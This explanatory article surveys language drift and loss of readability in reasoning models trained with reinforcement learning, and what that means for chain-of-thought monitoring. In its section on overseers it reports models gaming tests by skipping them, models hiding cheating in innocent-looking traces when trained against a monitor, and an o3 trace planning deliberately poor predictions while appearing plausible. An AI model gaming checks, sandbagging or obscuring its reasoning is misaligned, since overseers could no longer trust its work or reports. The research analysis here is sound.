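# Language Drift and Loss of Readability When Reasoning Models Are Trained with Reinforcement Learning

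## What changes when a reasoning model's language drifts

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. The trace usually consists of ordinary sentences and equations, with an occasional correction. Some models, however, write traces that mix languages, use familiar words in unusual ways, or seem to make no sense. This movement away from ordinary human usage during training is called language drift, and the main suspected cause is reinforcement learning, which gives these models much of their skill.

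Take a small problem. A baker fills three trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls; how many remain? Here is an invented trace in plain English:

> Three trays of 12 rolls make 36 rolls. The baker sells 20 of them. 36 − 20 = 16, so 16 rolls remain.

And here is an invented trace for the same problem after drift:

> trays thrice 12, lantern 36. lantern shed 20, 剩 16. vantage vantage. Answer 16.

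A patient reader can work out what most of the drifted version means. "Lantern" stands for the running total, "shed" for subtraction, and 剩 is Chinese for "remaining". "Vantage" seems to serve no purpose. Both traces end in 16, so a program that checks only the final number will accept both.

### How training shapes a trace

A language model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model comes from the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, so it starts out with human wording. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, the starting point for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1,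 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning continues to train the model by imitation. Developers supply a question and an example response, and training raises the probability of each token in the example, including the wording of the trace if there is one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no example trace. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training favours the attempts that pass. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which adapted an older method by scoring responses with a checking function instead of a learned model of human preferences.

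DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives enough detail to follow a single training step. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version that went from base model to reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning in between. Each step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each, 512 in all. For a mathematics question, a rule gave an attempt 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. (A separate reward covered layout only: the reasoning and the answer had to sit between the right tags.) The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared the 16 attempts at a question with one another and gave each an "advantage":

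advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the baker's problem reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, within a limit on how much any one update can change. Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so if the drifted trace is among the four correct attempts, "lantern" and "vantage" receive the same credit as "36". If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to that step's reward signal.

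When a model happens to repeat a word after some good reasoning, the word is rewarded along with the reasoning. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), a LessWrong post, compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game. Such accidents don't necessarily accumulate, because over many attempts a useless word should appear in failures about as often as in successes, and the rewards and penalties should roughly cancel. The words at risk of being reinforced are those that tend to appear alongside good reasoning, whether or not they contribute to it.

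One part of DeepSeek's objective does hold the wording back, a penalty on KL divergence. This is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Suppose only two words are possible at some point in the trace. Human writers choose "total" 90% of the time and "lantern" 10%, and a model chooses each half the time. With the human distribution as P, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if the model matches the human writers and about 1.76 if the model reverses their percentages. As the model's probability of writing "total" approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit. The order of the two distributions matters, because with the model's distribution as P, the divergence is only about 2.30 even if the model always writes "lantern".

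Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, averaged over prompts. Nobody can compute this value because the human distribution is unknown, and they use it for proofs. DeepSeek instead penalized the divergence from the model being trained to a reference copy of it. The penalty had a weight of 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model to leave it room to explore. Because the reference moved along with the model, the penalty probably slows drift more than it bounds it.

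### Four kinds of unreadable text

"Unreadable" covers at least four things, and they have different causes.

Language mixing is the use of two or more human languages in one trace, as in "36 减去 20 is 16", where 减去 means "minus". R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in this way. Language mixing may not count as drift, however. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people switch languages too, and a reader who knows both languages can still understand the whole trace.

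Familiar words with new meanings are harder to notice because the sentence is still grammatical. Sullivan and Koller trained a small Llama model with RLVR on school arithmetic, and one of its traces refers to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. A single line like this could be a mistake, so showing that a word has gained a new meaning requires finding it used in the same new sense across many traces.

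Compressed shorthand leaves out connecting words or packs them into private labels, as in "3×12, less 20, 16 ok". Users of Anthropic's Claude models complain of a related style they call "Claudish". Sullivan and Koller quote an example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in plain English is "Only owners can merge". The plain version is shorter, so this style does not always save words.

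Random text, such as "36 of the, parcel Sept 16 16", can also come from errors in the software or hardware that runs a finished model for its users. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist found that nominally the same R1 model gave gibberish through one hosting company and readable traces through another, a difference that training did not cause.

Readers often can't tell from a short excerpt which of these they are seeing. Gibberish alone is poor evidence that a model has invented a language, because length can also produce it. Marjanović and colleagues observed that R1 sometimes became incoherent when its input or its own trace grew too long.

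### Readability, faithfulness and monitorability

Readability, or legibility, is how easily a reader can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades it from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that the person who asked the question can follow with ease. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still earn a 4. A fluent trace in a language other than the prompt's earns a 0, which is reasonable for a tool that serves the user but counts language mixing as illegibility. On hard benchmark questions, five models from 2025 averaged between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum score. The grader was a language model and saw only traces that led to correct answers, so the result shows that reasoning was readable in favourable conditions.

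The readability of a reasoning trace depends largely on who is reading it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the opening portions of stronger models' traces and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 reasoning models, at 81%, but ranked eleventh on this measure. Its traces were concise, and concise traces can omit steps that a weaker reader needs.

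Faithfulness describes how well the text reflects the computation behind the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a reasoning step faithful only if the model's internal activations encode the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. Fluent prose can fail this test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times. Text can also be unfaithful by omission. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of cases where misleading hints influenced open-weight reasoning models, the models did not acknowledge the hint, even in the trace.

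Readers also can't tell from a step's wording how much the step matters. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared two sentences from one trace on a competition geometry problem. Both sentences raised the possibility that the model had made an error. The researchers restarted the model many times from before and after each sentence and counted how often it reached its original, correct answer. One sentence made no difference, while the other raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%.

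Monitorability is whether a reader can use the trace to detect some property of the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable only if the monitor, a person or another model, beats a simple baseline on cases it has not seen. In the tests in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a monitor reads the trace but not the final answer and then predicts, for example, whether an outside influence affected the response. One common score is the geometric mean of two rates: the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor with rates of 90% and 40% scores 0.6, and one that flags every case scores zero.

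A monitor can still catch a bad plan written in odd language. In a trace that 1a3orn quotes, OpenAI's o3 model considers giving deliberately poor predictions and adds, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers". "Watchers" is an unusual word for people who might check the work, but the plan is clear. Monitors can also fail when the text is readable. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some computer code, a reasoning model's trace and verdict on the code's security, and the reference answer. The jury's grades for one model's analyses were exactly right 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Two human annotators agreed moderately well on the same material, so it could be judged with some consistency.

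### Why overseers want readable traces

Two papers from 2025 argue for overseeing reasoning models by reading their traces, and both warn that training could make this impossible. In March, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, reported on a frontier model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. The model had discovered reward hacks, which are ways to get the reward without doing the work. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and another raised an error that caused the tests to be skipped. A monitor built on the older GPT-4o caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the trace, with a similar rate of false alarms. The researchers labeled the hacks with a text search for the two known ones, so the figures don't measure how well the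 monitor catches hacks that nobody had noticed.

Baker and colleagues then trained another model with the monitor's verdict as part of the reward. After enough of this training, the model kept cheating but wrote traces that looked innocent. The traces were still readable but less useful to the monitor. They concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", in the form of worse performance or higher cost, and avoid putting strong optimization pressure on the trace.

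Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made the more general argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025). In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier language models, information moves through a fixed stack of layers for each token. It can return from later layers to earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes. A sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, and harmful acts that need such planning should leave evidence there. But the architecture guarantees only that the information is present, and a model could in principle give its tokens meanings that no human can decode. Korbak and colleagues relied on the habits of human language that models acquire from their original training text to keep the trace understandable, and they warned that larger-scale reinforcement learning on outcomes might no longer reward those habits.

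Some researchers have also built models that use continuous thoughts, internal vectors that the model takes as its next input instead of written tokens. Korbak and colleagues listed such designs as a separate threat to oversight, since these models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

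## The mathematical case that rewarding answers leaves wording unconstrained

Korbak and colleagues argued informally that training on outcomes might stop rewarding human-like wording. In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller formalized this concern in three theorems. According to Theorems 1 and 2, a model's language can drift from human usage without limit under RLVR, but only by a finite amount under supervised fine-tuning. Theorem 3, which is more contentious, is that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can earn.

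### Drift as a distance

Sullivan and Koller treat a model π as a probability distribution over pairs. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every combination of a trace z and an answer y. Human language, P, is a distribution over the same pairs. With E_x for the average over the prompts that people write, their definition of drift becomes

LD(π) = E_x [ KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

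A standard identity splits this divergence into a part for the traces and a part for the answers that follow them:

KL over pairs = KL over traces + average KL over answers, given the trace

The expected reward on a dataset of questions and reference answers is the average probability that the model gives the reference answer:

R(π) = E_(x, y) [ π(y | x) ], where π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

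The sum runs over every possible trace, so wording affects the reward only through the answers that come after it.

Suppose solutions to the baker's problem come in two styles. People use style A 99% of the time and style B 1% of the time, and a model answers correctly 70% of the time with either. The table shows what happens as the model stops using style A. Divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The last column is the cross-entropy on human text, which is the loss that supervised fine-tuning reduces, counting only the choice of style.

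| Model's use of style A | Divergence of the traces | Expected reward | Cross-entropy on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.0001% | 13.6 | 0.7 | 13.7 |

Each further tenfold cut in the model's use of style A adds about 2.3 nats to the divergence, while the reward stays the same. The imitation loss rises with the divergence, so fine-tuning on human text would push the model back toward style A.

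The numbers would be the same if style B were as easy to read as style A, for example if A ended with "so 16 rolls remain" and B with "which leaves 16 rolls". Drift, as measured by this divergence, is a loose guide to readability because it rises when a model stops writing what people write, regardless of what it writes instead. If people used two plain phrasings equally often and a model only ever used one of them, its drift would be infinite. A model that wrote gibberish in half its traces and matched human writers in the rest would have a drift of at most 0.69 nats.

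### What each kind of training permits

In their proofs, Sullivan and Koller define an RLVR run as any sequence of models in which expected reward never falls, and a fine-tuning run as any sequence in which cross-entropy on the example texts never rises. Neither definition specifies an algorithm. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that people, example texts and models all give every possible text a nonzero probability.

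Theorem 1 holds for any starting model, any human distribution and any dataset that meets these assumptions:

sup LD(π_n) = ∞, over all RLVR runs

In other words, for any level of drift, some permitted run exceeds it. To prove this, Sullivan and Koller take the trace that people are least likely to write for each question and attach the dataset's most common answer to it. Let π* be a model that always produces that pair. For the baker's problem, it might print "vantage" a hundred times and then 16. They mix π* with the starting model π₀ in growing proportions:

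π_n = 1/(n + 1) · π₀ + n/(n + 1) · π*

Because no model receives more reward than π*, every mixture receives at least as much as π₀. As n grows, the probability that the mixtures assign to every other trace, including nearly everything people write, approaches zero, and the divergence grows without limit.

The proof goes from π₀ to π_n in one jump, which the definition of a run allows, but Sullivan and Koller don't show that gradient updates would ever take such a path. The model π* also gives the right answer whatever its trace contains, so it doesn't have to reason in text at all. The proof does establish that a reward on answers does not by itself rule out extreme drift.

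Theorem 2 supplies the contrast. For fine-tuning on a fixed distribution of example texts D, there is a finite number γ that no run's drift can exceed. For a single prompt, the proof arrives at

KL(P‖π_n) ≤ KL(P‖D) + r_max · KL(D‖π_n) + (r_max − r_min)

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ratios of a text's probability under P to its probability under D. The first term is constant, because neither human language nor the dataset changes during training. The middle term can't rise above its starting value on average, because fine-tuning never raises cross-entropy, which equals KL(D‖π_n) plus a constant. One more factor adjusts for differences between the dataset's prompts and the prompts people write.

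A finite limit can still be enormous, because the ratio r_max compares whole texts and small differences at each token multiply. If people were only 10% more likely than the dataset to choose each of 200 tokens, the ratio for that text would be 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. The limit also depends on what the examples contain, and a model that imitates garbled traces will write garbled text. Sullivan and Koller compare worst cases, and they accept that a particular fine-tuning run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

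### Whether limiting drift must cost reward

Theorem 3 concerns a developer who sets a cap on drift. Write B(ε) for all the models whose drift is at most ε. For every ε there is a larger δ such that

max R(π) over B(δ) > max R(π) over B(ε)

A model that always gives the most common reference answer earns the highest possible reward. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift and lies outside every cap. Blending a little of this model into the highest-reward model under a given cap increases the reward, so the blend must lie outside that cap. The blend still gives every text some probability, so its drift is finite, and δ is that drift.

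Sullivan and Koller conclude from this that progress at the frontier will require accepting more and more language drift. But the divergence in their argument can come entirely from the answers. A model could write the same plain English traces as people do, in the same proportions, and always finish with the right answer. The trace part of its divergence would be zero and the answer part infinite, so by this measure it would have drifted as far as a model can.

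Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift. They argue that human traces are mostly wrong on a task that most people fail, so a model that reproduced those traces and then gave right answers would have to be using the words in a different sense. This fairly describes a model that copies human mistakes. But a model can also write a correct solution in ordinary English that few people would have found, so its traces differ from human ones in content but not in language. The definition counts both cases as drift, so Theorem 3 does not prove that traces must become unreadable.

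The theorem also doesn't establish how much a cap on drift would reduce reward, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. Suppose that people answer a type of question correctly 95% of the time, that a model's traces match theirs, and that answers count only as right or wrong. The model can reach 99% accuracy with a drift of 0.04 nats and 99.9999% with 0.49, so a cap of half a nat would reduce reward by almost nothing. If people are right only 5% of the time, 99% accuracy takes about 4.2 nats. A cap on total drift reduces reward more as tasks get harder for people, but in this example the reduction has nothing to do with wording.

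Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested Theorem 3 by experiment, but they cite DeepSeek's report that rewarding traces for staying in one language slightly reduced performance. That result concerns one constraint on wording, and it would be just as expected if the theorem were false.

### How training can reward a useless word

A reward that doesn't depend on wording neither prevents drift nor favors it, but wording can still drift by chance. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the baker's problem and four are correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If "vantage" appears once in each of three correct attempts and once in a wrong one, the advantages applied to the word sum to 3 − 1 = +2. The update makes the word more likely, even though it didn't contribute to the correct answers.

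*EP-GRPO* (2026) points out that shared credit can even reinforce mistakes if they occur in successful attempts. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) found a similar mismatch in puzzles and web-shopping tasks, where a few actions mostly decided the outcome but reasoning tokens dominated the update.

Over many attempts, though, such accidents should roughly cancel. If "vantage" falls at random into four of the eight attempts, there are 70 equally likely arrangements. The net push is positive in 17, negative in 17 and zero in the other 36. A word gets a steady push only if it has a lasting correlation with success. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) argues that training concentrates on the tokens that decide correctness and narrows the model's choices only mildly elsewhere.

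Biddulph describes such correlations in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a LessWrong post from April 2025. He calls reasoning vestigial if training reinforced it because it accompanied success, and it persists even though it doesn't help the model. His main example is an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues in which a model learned to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule. One rule was to approve applicants whose net income was negative. A model that mentions income normally treats high income as a good sign, which leads to the wrong answer under this rule. Traces that left out income and discussed something else, such as a master's degree, tended to do better. Across the rules, training generally increased mentions of the deciding attribute when using it was correlated with correct answers at the start, and reduced them when it was correlated with wrong ones.

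Arditi then made a trained model answer without a reasoning trace. The model had followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time with a trace, but did so 73.6% of the time without one, or 81.3% when the prompt asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph read this as evidence that the model mostly didn't need its reasoning, and attributed the drop to the unfamiliar format. But the trace may still have helped the model follow the rule. If approvals and rejections were equally common, guessing would score 50%, so 73.6% is about halfway between guessing and full performance.

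Useless text is also more likely to persist when training doesn't penalize length. One commenter on the post expected a length penalty to remove most of it. Biddulph agreed that it probably would, but warned that pressure for brevity could teach models to hide reasoning in fewer tokens. He also guessed that one OpenAI model had learned to drop words such as "the" and "is" because attempts that hit the length limit earned no reward. If so, the shorter wording was useful. But he argued in a comment on another post, *the unintelligibility is ours*, that o3's odd vocabulary looked more like gradual drift, since repeating a word several times in a row is inefficient.

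Once one wording is more common than another, training can widen the gap. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified learner that chooses directly among outcomes. For two outcomes with the same advantage a and probabilities p₁ and p₂, their equation becomes

rate of change of ln(p₁/p₂) = a · (p₁ − p₂)

The more likely outcome gets the larger update, even though both earn the same reward. Sinha and colleagues studied final results rather than wording, but the same equation applies if each style of solution counts as an outcome. If a model starts out writing like people do, the effect favours human wording. If it uses style A 99% of the time, the effect would entrench style A. An odd wording would benefit only after something else had made it common.

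### Why reinforcement learning may stay close to its starting point

Experiments also provide direct evidence that reinforcement learning moves models less than imitation does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a robot task. As the models improved at a new task, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty left their older skills nearly intact, while fine-tuning eroded them. The amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one. Sullivan and Koller's measure has the same form, with human language in place of the starting model.

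Shenfeld and colleagues then compared four training methods on the science questions, two that trained the model on its own attempts and two that trained it on text written in advance. At the same accuracy, the methods that used the model's own attempts produced much smaller divergences, whether or not they also penalized wrong answers. A model that learns from its own attempts can reinforce only text it already had some chance of writing.

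Discarding the wrong attempts from the starting model's distribution p and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions gives a new distribution q. Of all the distributions that are always right, q has the smallest KL divergence from p. This divergence, KL(q‖p), equals −ln(s), where s is the share of the starting model's attempts that are correct. It is about 1.4 nats for a model that succeeds a quarter of the time and 9.2 for one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

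Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradient methods converge to the nearest such solution if the available policies form a convex set and some regularity conditions hold. The policies a neural network can represent don't generally form a convex set. Even in the simplified learner that Sinha and colleagues studied, the proportions among correct outcomes shift during training, so the result depends on how the updates work. Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody knows whether their findings hold at frontier scale.

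The nearest solution consists entirely of the starting model's own correct traces, with their wording unchanged. Yet by Sullivan and Koller's definition it has drifted infinitely far, because it never gives a wrong answer.

Sullivan and Koller reply that novel tasks are the exception. When the starting model can already solve a problem some of the time, they expect training to draw out those solutions and leave the language mostly unchanged. When it can't, the model has to discover new behaviour, and because the reward doesn't constrain wording during that search, new ways of writing may emerge as a side effect. They present this as a hypothesis, separate from the theorems, and their training runs on three small models are consistent with it.

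The lemma supports part of the hypothesis, since the nearest solution is further away when successes are rare. But distance alone doesn't make wording strange, and a new method can usually be explained in familiar words. Rare successes could encourage odd wording more directly, by giving more weight to accidental features of a correct trace. If one attempt in 16 is correct, DeepSeek's formula gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so every peculiarity of that one trace is strongly reinforced. Sullivan and Koller do not make this argument, but it would help explain why novelty matters.

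### How a KL penalty changes the picture

Theorem 1 assumes that training pursues reward and nothing else. Many developers add a KL penalty like DeepSeek's, with a weight β and a reference model π_ref that is usually the starting model:

J(π) = expected reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work through the known solution. If y is a complete output, trace and answer together, and ζ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, the best possible policy is

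π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / ζ

Two outputs with equal rewards have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so for any β above zero their odds stay the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a problem because unusual correct answers never become more likely relative to common ones, but it helps protect readability. In the example of the two styles, the odds of style A among correct solutions are 99 to 1 both in the reference model and at the optimum. The reward still does not depend on wording, but even a tiny penalty preserves the original odds.

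Drift at the optimum is finite too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum gives every output some probability if the reference model does. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula implies that the optimum's drift can exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β. At a weight of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, this limit is 1,000 nats, which is very loose. The same weight multiplies the odds of a correct output against a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the optimum is right practically every time. Theorem 3 still applies, but keeping drift finite reduces the reward by far too little to matter.

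A penalty of the usual size should prevent aimless drift, but it does little to stop drift toward wording that earns even a slightly higher reward. Suppose developers add a bonus of 0.01 for brevity and only style B is short enough to earn it. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the bonus multiplies the odds of style B by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Among correct solutions, the ratio changes from 99 to 1 in favour of A to about 222 to 1 in favour of B. A bonus of only 0.0046 would make the styles equally common.

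This analysis describes the best possible policy, which real training may never reach. A network can't adjust the probability of each output separately, and the penalty also affects how it learns. In one set of experiments, *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2025) found that adding a KL penalty lowered accuracy when rewards were sparse, possibly because it kept the model from moving towards the few actions that earned a reward. DeepSeek's moving reference eases that restriction, but if an odd wording has become more common by accident by the time the developers update the reference, the penalty then preserves its higher probability.

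## Experiments with agents that learn to communicate and negotiate

Sullivan and Koller prove that a reward on outcomes permits extreme drift, but not that ordinary training produces it. Researchers had seen drift several years before reasoning models existed, in pairs of small neural networks that exchanged messages to complete a task. They first trained these networks, usually called agents, to imitate human text, and then trained them with a reward for the result. The researchers knew what each message was for and often had a human sentence to compare it with, so they could measure how the language changed.

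### Negotiating over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, studied a game in which two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Both see the same items, but each has private values for them that add up to 10 points. The players exchange text messages until one of them declares a deal, and then each separately records who gets what. If the records conflict, both score zero. In one game, an agent and a human divided a book, a hat and three balls. The agent valued the book at 6 points, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing, while the human valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent held out for the book and the hat and scored 10, and the human took the balls and scored 6.

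The researchers, most of them at Facebook, collected 5,808 dialogues between people and trained a small recurrent network to imitate them. (A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary.) The agent then negotiated against another copy of itself, and a policy gradient reinforced what it wrote. Each of its tokens received the credit

γ^(T − t) · (r − μ)

where r is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the token's position. The factor γ was 0.95, so later tokens counted for more. If the agent scored 9 when its average was 6, its last token would receive a credit of 3 and a token 20 places earlier about 1.1. As in RLVR, the credit depended on the outcome and not on whether the message was good English.

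When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents with reinforcement learning, the language diverged from English. They mention this only briefly and give no measurements. To limit the divergence, they froze the second agent, so it kept responding as it had learned to from human dialogues. They also trained the first agent to imitate those dialogues for one update after every four reinforcement learning updates.

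With these precautions, the drift was small. Perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, measures how poorly a model predicts human text. On test dialogues, it rose from 5.47 after imitation to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Cross-entropy therefore rose by about 0.07 nats per token, or roughly 3.5 nats over an average-length dialogue. Lewis and colleagues point out that the increase may reflect different negotiating decisions rather than worse English. Sullivan and Koller's measure has the same ambiguity.

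The gains from training depended heavily on the partner. Against the frozen agent, the trained one won by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average. Against people it averaged only 4.3, slightly less than the imitation-only agent's 4.7, because people more often walked away without a deal. Another version also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message. It often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. The words were still ordinary English but no longer signalled agreement. Lewis and colleagues suggest that these phrases usually came at the end of the human dialogues, when further haggling was rare, so the agent's simulations predicted that they would help its offer succeed.

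### What happened at Facebook in 2017

That summer, the experiments became a popular news story about machines out of control. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* was typical. Reports often quoted an exchange in which one agent wrote "Balls have zero to me" and then kept repeating "to me".

Mike Lewis gave a different account to the fact-checking site Snopes. In some early experiments, the researchers had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal, and after thousands of conversations the agents were using words in ways that people wouldn't. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they stopped those runs and changed the training. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis said. He didn't consider the divergence important or particularly surprising. Facebook had described the divergence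 and the remedy in a post in June, before the story spread. Dhruv Batra, another researcher, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", according to Business Standard.

The famous exchange also doesn't establish the less sensational claim that the agents had a private code. Batra suggested that an agent might say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. This is possible, but to confirm it, researchers would need to check whether the number of repetitions varied with the number of items the agent wanted. Later experiments showed that repetition can also mean very little.

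Other researchers had agents invent languages on purpose. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), Mordatch and Abbeel let agents with no human language exchange abstract symbols while working on shared tasks. The agents developed a code with a consistent vocabulary and a simple syntax. A reward for cooperation can therefore produce an orderly language that is not a human one. Later experiments tested how much English would survive if the agents already knew some.

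### English as the middle step in a translation

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game that made drift easy to measure. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had learned from translated talks, and they now practised on captions of photographs. Each round went as follows:

1. The first agent read a French caption and wrote an English message.
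2. The second agent read only the English message and assigned a probability to the correct German caption.
3. The first agent received the logarithm of that probability as its reward and updated its weights by policy gradient.
4. The second agent learned by imitation to produce the correct German from the message it had received.

The researchers also had correct English captions but used them only for evaluation. They scored both translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. A fall in the English score indicates drift. They also capped the length of each message, because the first agent tended to repeat the same token and had no incentive to stop.

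They then added two constraints to the reward. The first was the log probability of the English message under a separate language model, which favours fluent English regardless of its meaning. The second, visual grounding, used a model trained to match captions with images to measure how well the message identified the right photograph. The table gives average scores for the setup in which the language model was trained on Wikipedia text.

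| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Grounding only | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Language model only | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Language model and grounding | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Without constraints, the English score fell by more than half while the German score improved. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several more times. The second agent still produced a German sentence about an older man in black looking at the table, although it changed the jacket to a shirt.

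The agents mainly dropped function words. When a reference translation contained the word "to", the unconstrained agent produced it 22% of the time, compared with 62% for the agent with both constraints. The rates for nouns were closer, at 38% and 43%, because the agent receiving the translations relied more on nouns than on grammar.

The language model constraint restored the grammar but preserved the meaning less well. With that constraint alone, the message about the old man was nearly correct, but it lacked the word "black" and had stray quotation marks at the end. Quotation marks are common in the text that language models learn from and rare in captions, so the agent had probably found that adding them was an easy way to raise its fluency score. Adding the photograph as a constraint restored the word "black". When the language model was trained on image captions instead of Wikipedia,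 the two constraints together brought the English score to 26.2, close to its starting value.

Lee and colleagues also found a clear case of a familiar word taking on a new meaning. In one unconstrained run, the first agent wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contained "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, yet the second agent correctly translated "punk" as *Kind*, German for "child".

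The rules of the game suggest how this could happen. If the first agent writes "punk" for "child" a few times by accident, the second agent learns to translate it as *Kind*. Suppose the second agent then assigns *Kind* a probability of 0.9 after "punk" but only 0.6 after "child". The wrong word now earns ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, more reward than the right one, so the first agent uses it more often, and the second gets more practice at reading it. In the previous section, accidental wording tended to cancel out over many attempts, but here it can come to earn more reward because the second agent learns to understand it.

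However, drift did not lead to the best performance: the unconstrained agents ended with worse English and worse German than any of the constrained pairs. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which concerns the highest reward any model could earn rather than the reward reached in training. But it weakens the case that developers will face a trade-off between readability and performance in practice. Keeping to English narrowed the range of codes the agents had to search, which seems to have helped them in this game.

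### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

A low score against reference English translations doesn't show whether the grammar or the meaning is wrong. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) treats these as separate kinds of drift and adds a third, which can occur even when every message is fluent and true.

In the game, a speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes. Only the speaker knows which scene is the target, and it sends a message to help the listener choose. Both are rewarded if the listener chooses correctly. The scenes show two children, Mike and Jenny, and each scene has several captions written by people.

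Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. The researchers measured it by the log probability of a message under a language model that was not given the scene. Semantic drift is a loss of literal accuracy, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. They measured it with a second language model that was also given the target scene, and by counting the words a message shared with human captions. Pragmatic drift is a difference between what a message conveys to the speaker's partner and to a person. They measured it roughly by the gap between the success rates of the training partner and human listeners.

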